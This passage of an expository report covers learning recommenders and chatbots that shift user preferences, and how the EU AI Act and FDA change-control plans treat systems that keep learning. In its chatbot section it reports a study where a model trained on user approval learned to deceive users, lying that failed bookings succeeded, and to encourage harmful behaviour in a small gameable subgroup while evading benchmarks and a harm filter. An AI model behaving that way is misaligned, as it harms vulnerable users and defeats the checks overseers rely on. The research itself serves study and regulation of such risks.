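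Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own earlier actions. It brought failures in the unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary learners, with some exceptions for small populations and very short intervals. It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the make-up of the audience change faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity.

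The news app illustrates one way that swapping can fail. If the engineers randomly reassign users between the two versions after every visit, half of all users are hooked by the second visit, so the provocative version averages 0.65 clicks while the calm version still gets 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation benefits whichever learner comes next, but a hooked user is worth more only to a version that shows provocative posts.

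### Predicting preference shifts before release

An alternative is to estimate how a policy would change users' preferences and penalize that change, which is called an induced preference shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues set out a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

Engineers can forecast how a new recommendation policy would change users' preferences before any real user encounters it. They start with logs of what users saw and chose. They have to assume how preferences translate into choices, for example that people are more likely to pick items they like more. They then train a neural network to infer each user's preferences from past choices, and check it by how well it predicts the next choice. To test the policy, they let it make recommendations to simulated users, use the network to predict each choice and the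 user's preferences afterward, and repeat the cycle.

The engineers also need a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspicious. One crude choice is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how preferences would develop if the recommender chose at random. The distance from a safe shift is

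D = Σ E[engagement under the induced preferences − engagement under the safe preferences]

where the sum covers all time steps and E is the average. In effect, it measures how much less the person would have enjoyed the same items if the system had not changed them. In training, Carroll and colleagues reward a policy for items that users would also have enjoyed with their initial preferences and with their naturally shifted ones.

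They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Policy | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under naturally shifted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Plain reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, but from users who would have disliked the same items before their preferences shifted. The short-sighted policy also shifts preferences, though less. Penalizing the shift removes most of it and reduces engagement by about 30%.

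These figures come from training directly on the simulated users, which a company could not do with real users without exposing them to the risk. When Carroll and colleagues trained the policies inside the learned user model instead, the penalty again worked. However, the learned model overestimated the plain RL policy's combined score over the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. The penalized policy still scored higher under the learned model, so the model looks more useful for comparing candidate policies than for certifying that one of them is harmless.

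Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards shifting preferences, and they simulated preferences along a single dimension, though real people's are more complicated. The result also depends heavily on the choice of safe shift. A random feed in the news app would hook seven out of eight users within three visits, so the "natural" user is a hooked one. Using initial preferences avoids this only if they are weighted heavily enough. With a weight of ν, a calm post scores 0.5 + 0.5ν and a provocative post shown to a hooked user scores 0.9 + 0.4ν. Only a weight of at least 4 rules out hooking at every discount factor, but Carroll and colleagues weighted all three measures equally.

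A system can influence its users even if it repeats a single recommendation and learns nothing. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people as moving toward content they like and away from content they dislike. It represents preferences and items as arrows of length 1, and a person's liking for an item ranges from −1 to 1, depending on the angle between the arrows. Under the paper's formula for a user whose sensitivity falls over time, showing one item ten times raises a mild liking from 0.2 to 0.91. Any item the person slightly liked at first would show a similar rise, so high final ratings are poor evidence that the system learned what the person wanted.

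Dean and Morgenstern show how, with a varied enough catalogue, a system can mix items so that their effects on a user's preferences roughly cancel out and the preferences stay close to where they began. But keeping preferences exactly as they were is a questionable aim. Carroll and colleagues also reject it, and use initial preferences as only one measure among several.

### How far users can steer their own feed

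A user's control over the feed is easier to measure than the user's state of mind. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, propose two kinds of measure of this control. Reachability is the highest probability of being recommended a particular item that a user could achieve by rating things differently. An auditor can calculate it for the next k recommendations, or for today's recommendations if the user had rated the last k items differently. Stability is low if another person's ratings can greatly change what the user sees.

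Checking whether different ratings would have changed a user's feed helps to separate the user's choices from the system's. Suppose a user gets almost nothing but cat videos. If giving some of them bad ratings would have produced a more varied feed, the user had control and used it to get cat videos. If no ratings would have made a difference, the system had taken that control away.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate these measures directly. An outsider can approximate them by altering some ratings slightly and seeing how the recommendations change. Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on a public set of a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Both gave the same results for stability, but the outside approach found less reachability, so an outside auditor could underestimate how much control users have. Matrix factorization, an older technique that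 describes each user and film by a short list of numbers, gave people more control over their own recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but it also let other people's ratings affect those recommendations more.

These measures would not detect the news app's influence on its users. A user hooked on provocative posts still has plenty of reach, because rating those posts badly would bring back calm ones, but the user no longer wants to do that.

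### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

Systems that talk can influence people more directly than systems that rank posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already had safety training, on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model. A company could run the same cycle with real customers, who would rate replies for free.

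The researchers used 128,000 starting conversations in four settings:

- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, violence or theft. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which users could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.
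- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it they had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Long-term planning contributed little, because the conversations lasted only one or two steps. In the therapy setting, approval came immediately after the harmful reply, so even a learner that valued only immediate reward (a discount factor of zero) would learn to give such replies. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show a clear increase in harm.

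Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made most of the simulated users sensible. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, and it still did so when the descriptions contained other cues instead of hints of gullibility. Harm confined to such a small group can look like noise in an average over all users.

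Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original, and those trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The benchmarks use general questions, without the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Using another language model to review conversations like those in training worked better for detecting open encouragement of harm, but it could miss subtle steering. It also requires access to the training conversations, which an outside assessor may not have.

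One countermeasure, mixing safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved benchmark scores. Another, filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful, helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

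Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training, so the result isn't limited to one model. But none of the ratings came from real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. Some evidence suggests that real people's approval can be gamed too. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred the flattering ones. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much.

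### Evidence from real users

The largest test of covert influence over time found little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

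This finding makes it less plausible that chatbots are secretly shifting mass opinion, but it is weaker evidence about systems that learn. The chatbot had a fixed instruction about one subject and could follow it only when that subject came up. A system trained on users' reactions could concentrate on the people who respond and the subjects they respond to, as the model did with 2% of users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

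*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in open conversation, largely because it supplied more information faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the opinion change from talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Models given extra training for persuasion were up to 51% more convincing to real people, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. The most persuasive arguments were dense with facts, but denser arguments tended to be less accurate. So rewarding a system for changing minds could also favour false statements, even if nobody asked for them.

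In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that such results have not carried over to the real world. People rarely debate a chatbot designed to change their minds, but they scroll through ranked feeds every day. Several field experiments have measured how the ranking affects them.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more emotional and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about the other political side, and they did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry posts but may have strengthened echo chambers.

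In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made users' opinions more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect. This asymmetry would make sense if the influence persists after the algorithm is switched off, as it does in the news app, where users who get hooked stay hooked. Lasting influence would also explain how earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms could find no political effects even if the algorithm had previously had some.

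In the X experiment, neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party, but more targeted changes to the feed did so in other studies. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. People who saw more of these posts became colder toward the other side, and people who saw fewer became warmer. The shift was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer". The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that this was roughly equal to three years of natural change. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months. On average, the rankings reduced hostility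 between political camps.

These experiments show that ranking changes people. The effect on each person is modest but could matter across a whole platform. None of the experiments shows that a platform's software learned to change people because doing so would increase later engagement. An engagement-based ranking may promote hostile posts only because people click them immediately.

### Telling manipulation from ordinary change

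The size of a change in belief does not show whether it was caused by manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that gave people facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade them, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, a large change that most people would not call manipulation. The only variation that clearly weakened the effect was an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

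Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering includes some influence that users want. It compares a system's recommendations with those the same training would produce if recommendations could not change users. A language-learning app may start with dull exercises because they enable students to enjoy novels later. If the exercises taught students nothing, the same training would produce different recommendations. The app therefore meets the definition of tampering, even though its students signed up to learn.

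It matters whether users endorse the ways a system changes them, but their answers depend on when they are asked. A hooked user of the news app may say that the provocative posts are great, although the same person would have objected a month earlier. Asking in advance lets the earlier self reject even changes that come from good arguments. Krueger and colleagues suggest removing the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. This would avoid part of the problem, because people could still change their minds.

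Deception is easier to judge, because hardly anyone would approve of being told that a failed booking had succeeded. An auditor can compare what a chatbot told the user with what a booking tool returned. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but an investigator still has to find out what a system did and why.

The logs of a system that plans ahead may show signs that it is influencing its users. The news app shows new users provocative posts that earn 0.4 clicks when calm ones would earn 0.5. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, about a quarter of the posts the recommender showed were ones its users seldom clicked. If a policy chooses actions with a lower immediate reward more often than its exploration rate explains, those actions probably lead to a higher reward later. The reason may be harmless, as it is when a system assigns a dull grammar exercise, so an auditor would also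 have to compare users before and after. This pattern would not appear in the logs of the chatbot that encouraged drug use, because each harmful reply earned approval immediately.

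## What a conformity assessment covers, and what it misses

Unequal treatment and influence over users can both develop after release, but EU product law requires most checks before release. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern by requiring the providers of certain systems, meaning the companies that market them under their own names, to show that the systems meet its requirements before anyone uses them. The Act also has special rules for systems that keep learning. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left those rules unchanged.

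### Which systems need an assessment

The heaviest duties fall on systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can enter that class through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment. The recruitment entry expressly covers placing targeted job adverts, so the job site with its two adverts would be high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system by declaring that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, as most personalized advertising does.

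Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside assessor. For systems that target job adverts, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It reviews its own quality management, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.

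Most feeds and shop recommenders are not on the list and need no such assessment. They do fall under Article 5, which bans some practices outright, including harmful manipulation. That ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the objective or only the effect. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, for example by gaming human feedback. The guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

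The ban could plausibly cover the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in simulated users. The news app would be a harder case, because it is difficult to describe a habit of clicking provocative posts as significant harm to any one reader. The ban applies for as long as a system runs, so drift is no defence, but an authority needs evidence before it can act. On the largest platforms, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act, and the Omnibus makes the platforms' Digital Services Act audits the office's starting point.

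### Changes that require a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

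Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes in advance. The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it makes them, so a note that the system will learn from clicks is not enough.

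Under the recital, a system should undergo a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, but under the article the change must actually affect it. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not override its articles, so a provider has some room to argue that a risky change turned out to be harmless.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept of substantial modification to older EU rules for ordinary products. Under those rules, a modification is generally substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer then has to assess the product again, but need not repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect. If the same approach applied to AI, a new assessment could be much cheaper than the first.

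### Duties that continue after release

If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15(4) requires the provider to build it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The article doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is allowed, so the job site's provider could point out that the site shows the trailing advert to 5% of visitors and corrects its click counts for how often it showed each advert. Both steps make the estimates more accurate, but neither would narrow the gap between groups A and B. Southerners really do click L slightly more often, so accurate estimates lead the site to its unequal policy.

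Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. Recital 155 calls this monitoring key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers also have to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. A job site that discovered unlawful discrimination in its adverts might therefore have to report it. But the provider writes its own monitoring plan, and a site that monitored only clicks would not detect the discrimination.

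Measuring the gap requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must keep it secure and delete it afterwards. The article also applies to other AI systems under similar conditions, especially where outputs influence future inputs. The company behind a feed could therefore use such data too, but the article does not require it to look for bias.

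### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including job adverts, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

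Systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The operator of a job site that launched in November 2027 and has since changed only by learning could argue that changes to its parameters were not changes to its design. If regulators accepted that argument, the site might never need an assessment, however much its behaviour changed.

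Guidance could settle such questions. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the substantial modification rules in practice, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among its planned documents. The Commission had not published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and does not appear to have done so since. In May, it released a draft on which systems count as high-risk. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reported that this draft had missed a February deadline. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by September 2027.

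### Why one assessment misses drift

Even a careful and honest assessment by the job site's provider could miss the gap that later opens between the groups, for four reasons.

An outcome test examines the policy running at the time, and on assessment day that policy treated both groups alike. The update rule that later produced the gap between them was already in the code but had not yet affected what users saw. The Act lets an assessment go further, since the documentation has to describe predetermined changes. But a provider that describes them in general terms and tests only the current policy will still find nothing wrong.

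Test users may also respond differently from real ones. The two adverts are nearly tied in the south. If paid testers there clicked H 5.2% of the time instead of 4.8%, perhaps because they ignored the long commute to the better-paid job, the site would learn to favour H in both districts and the test would end with no gap. A small panel may also miss the users who matter most. If 2% of users are gameable, as in the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems on the public before release, under official oversight. But participants normally have to give informed consent, and people who know they are in a trial may behave more carefully than usual.

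Some harm takes longer to develop than a test lasts. The site needs to try its adverts on about 186,000 southern visitors. If it used only 1,000, with half seeing each advert, L would finish ahead only slightly more than half of the time. Influence on users is even slower because they have to change first. The news app's bandit begins to favour provocative posts at around the eleventh visit per user, so in a test of five visits it would favour calm ones.

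Finally, the provider decides how much change to foresee. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines who has to reassess what later. The job site's provider could write any of these descriptions into its documentation:

| Change that the provider foresees | Is the settled policy covered? | Data needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| The site will learn which advert gets more clicks in each district | Yes | None |
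| H's probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95 in each district | Yes | Propensities |
| H's probability stays between 0.66 and 0.95 in each district | No, it is 0.05 in the south | Propensities |
| Group B's chance of seeing H is at least 80% of group A's | No, it is 30% | Propensities and group membership |

A gap of 54 percentage points counts as a foreseen change under either of the first two descriptions. A broad description should require more work from the provider, which has to show that the system would comply in every state the description allows. But a provider that assesses itself may not have to defend that analysis to anyone until an authority investigates.

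### Routine retraining of a hiring tool

Schnurr gives an everyday example of such a change. A retailer buys a tool that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. This probably requires a new assessment, since the purpose and the risks have changed.

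In a less clear-cut version, the department only retrains the tool periodically on the last twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the tool's performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. Schnurr does not settle whether this is a substantial modification, but treats the initial assessment as the reference point. If that assessment described periodic retraining and set limits on its effects, the retailer is probably safe. If it did not, and the shift affects compliance, the retailer could become the legal provider of a modified system and have to assess it.

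Small shifts can also accumulate. Suppose women and men start with equal chances of reaching the shortlist, and each retraining lowers women's chance relative to men's by 2%. After twelve retrainings, women's chance is 78% of men's. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would create extra work for companies.

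### Whether unforeseen learning counts as a modification

The Act's wording does not exempt learning that the provider did not foresee. The exception covers only predetermined changes, and the definition of a substantial modification does not require intent. Suppose the job site's provider had declared a range of 0.66 to 0.95 for H, and a fault in the code let the learner lower H to 0.05 in the south. That unforeseen change would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance.

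Schnurr accepts that learned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But he wants regulators to keep routine changes outside the regime as a rule, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid more compliance work. The paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in this outcome, although the views are Schnurr's own.

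*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using outside tools, and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On this view, such an agent would fail a reassessment. An agent that keeps memories between sessions, for example, may come to behave in ways its provider did not assess, and the draft standards do not cover this.

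The two positions need not conflict over the job site, where every change can be traced in the log. They are more likely to conflict over a system such as ByteDance's Monolith, which went through many states a day that nobody saved in full. Schnurr's approach would require the provider to have foreseen such updates and kept their effects within limits. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion, if it extends beyond agents, would also require the provider to be able to trace what changed.

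Treating unforeseen learning as a substantial modification is difficult in practice because a new assessment is supposed to happen before the modified system reaches users. A system that learns automatically puts each change into use at once, and the provider finds out later, if at all. If the change has broken a requirement, the Act already obliges the provider to correct, disable or withdraw the system, and restoring an earlier version may be quicker than a new assessment. Whether the change counts as a substantial modification matters more when it is unclear if the system still complies, as when a hiring tool becomes somewhat less accurate for one group. A strict reading of the term would then require a new assessment, while a lenient one would leave the matter to the provider's own monitoring.

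### Certifying the learning procedure

If a system's policy will change after the assessment, the assessor can examine how the system learns. The Act's exception for predetermined changes relies on this idea, as do the change plans that US regulators accept for medical devices.

It would work well on the job site. Once the site starts learning, H's probability in each district is either 0.95 or 0.05, so there are only four possible policies. Two treat the districts alike and produce no gap, while the other two produce a 54-point gap, one in favour of group A and the other in favour of group B. An assessor who had the update rule and the number of people from each group in each district could have found this worst case on the first day, without any test users.

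A real system has too many possible policies to list, so its provider would have to prove that some limit holds whatever the system learns. One way is to build in bounds like those of Celis and colleagues, which software can enforce at every step.

The limit also has to protect people if the population changes. Bounds of 0.66 and 0.95 on H satisfy the 80% rule when four fifths of group A live in the north and four fifths of group B live in the south. If those shares rose to nine tenths, group B's chance of seeing H would fall to 75% of group A's, even with the bounds in force. Raising the lower bound to 0.76 would make the rule hold wherever people live, because every visitor's chance would lie between 0.76 and 0.95, and 0.76 is 80% of 0.95. On this site, that change would lower the overall click rate only from 5.41% to 5.40%.

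The certificate would have to cover everything that steers the learning, which may extend well beyond the learner itself. At Kuaishou, a second model supplies much of the reward. Engineers also choose between versions by comparing them on live users, and Schnurr notes that such a comparison might legally count as either research or the release of a modified system. An approved change to one system can also disrupt another. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor recalibrates a model that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its change plan allows. A separate system that uses those scores to trigger alarms about patients on the ward may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

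Someone also has to notice when the running system leaves its certified range, and to understand changes within that range. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is named for cases in which experts cannot explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. The information needed to explain the difference may not exist, may be inaccessible, or may be too technical to use in time. On the job site, the log would show which click put H ahead in the south, but changes in a neural network that receives new parameters every minute have no such simple explanation.

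Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers choose a set of measures at the initial assessment, track them after release, and sort the results into a few levels. In their toy example, the only measure is accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. Crossing a boundary triggers a response such as a rollback or a new assessment. Changes within a level are permitted, but the provider tells users about those large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. On the job site, the measure could be group B's chance of seeing H relative to group A's, with a boundary at 80%. A fall from 100% to 81% would stay within the permitted level, so people would learn of it only through the disclosure rule. Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that no single method determines the right measures and boundaries, so the provider's choices would again need scrutiny.

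Limits on probabilities are much less effective against manipulation. Suppose the news app's provider guaranteed that no user would have more than a 5% chance of getting a provocative post on any visit. At that rate, 79% of users would see at least one within 30 visits, and in that example one is enough to hook them. A useful guarantee would have to limit how much the system changes its users, which the provider cannot observe before release. The provider could use simulated users, as Carroll and colleagues did, but their learned user model overrated the policy that shifted preferences most.

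## Approving updates in advance or one by one

A regulator has three basic ways to handle a system that learns. It can lock the system, so that only the assessed version may run. It can approve a range of changes in advance and let the system update freely within it. Or it can require every update to be tested before it reaches users.

On the job site, a lock would keep the probability of showing H at 0.5 in both districts. Groups A and B would see H equally often, and the overall click rate would stay at 5.2%. A pre-approved range of 0.66 to 0.95 would raise the click rate to 5.41% but leave a 17-point gap in how often the two groups see H.

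If the regulator instead tested each update against the 80% rule, the outcome would depend partly on luck. Suppose H led in both districts early on. The site would propose favouring H everywhere, pass the test, and keep that policy with a click rate of 5.38%. If L led in the south from the start, the proposal would fail and the site would stay at 5.2%.

Locked models become less accurate as time passes. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict a review's star rating from its text. The locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over the following decade. A locked model that predicted deaths in intensive care got worse more slowly; its error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10 in ten years. The hospital data may understate the change, because anonymization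 had shifted the dates.

Some systems update too quickly for anyone to test every update. Kuaishou's cluster takes in up to 107 weight updates a minute, which leaves no time to run a trial between one and the next. A test of such a system would have to cover the changes accumulated over a day or a week.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the second approach furthest. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan describes such changes in advance. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

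The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. Both ask for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The FDA's 2024 version asks for details of data collection, retraining, testing and release, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
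- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and together.

The 2024 version gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new authorization to market that ability, because the plan did not mention it.

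A manufacturer must not release a planned change that fails its test, and a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal to sell. The FDA also reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act's exception for predetermined changes, the job site's provider would assess its own plan.

These plans may cover automatic updates, which the 2024 version calls "continuous learning". The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency early. There is little public evidence of how well this works. The FDA had authorized plans for around 107 devices by mid-2025, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*, but a plan may cover only updates that engineers prepare and test by hand. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating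 Cancer Planning AI* (2026) may describe an exception, although "self-updating" could also mean that engineers release planned updates.

Interest in the approach is spreading. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalized its own principles in August 2026, in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). That same month, the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

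### Planning or monitoring

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), published the year the FDA first proposed such plans, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on planning for future changes. A system can become unreliable because its new patients differ from those in its training data, or because the link between symptoms and disease has changed. These changes are unplanned, and they affect locked systems too.

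The job site example partly supports this argument. A vaguely worded plan would permit the 54-point gap, while anyone monitoring how often each group saw H would notice it. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected people, and someone still has to choose in advance the limit to check against. In its 2024 version, the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after release, so the disagreement is mostly about where regulators should put their effort.

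### How small changes add up

Suppose the job site changes its probabilities gradually, and its engineers compare each update with the version before it. An update passes if it widens the gap between the groups by no more than 0.5 points. To get from the certified policy to the settled one, H's probability has to rise by 0.45 in the north and fall by 0.45 in the south. If the site spreads this over 108 equal updates, each one widens the gap by

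0.6 × (0.45 + 0.45) / 108 = 0.005

or exactly 0.5 points. All 108 updates pass, and the gap reaches 54 points. At one update a day, this takes less than four months.

Comparing every update with the certified policy stops this. With the same 0.5-point limit, the second update fails because the total gap is 1 point. With a 5-point limit, the eleventh update fails.

The total change is also easier to measure than a single step. Suppose the engineers estimate the gap from a sample of visitors who have stated their group. They would need about 80,000 visitors from each group to distinguish a gap of 0.5 points from chance, but about 800 for a gap of 5 points.

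The FDA's 2024 version recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. US law also limits creep from one product to the next. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. But once the FDA clears a modified version in a later application, that version can serve as the reference, so some creep remains possible over several rounds.

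A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the most recently accepted one, the accepted drugs can get steadily worse. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether software updates could have the same effect.

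One study simulated diagnostic software with two measures of accuracy: sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points worse.

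The table gives the sensitivity under five approval rules in three of the simulations. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (final) | Every proposal is much better (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
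| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
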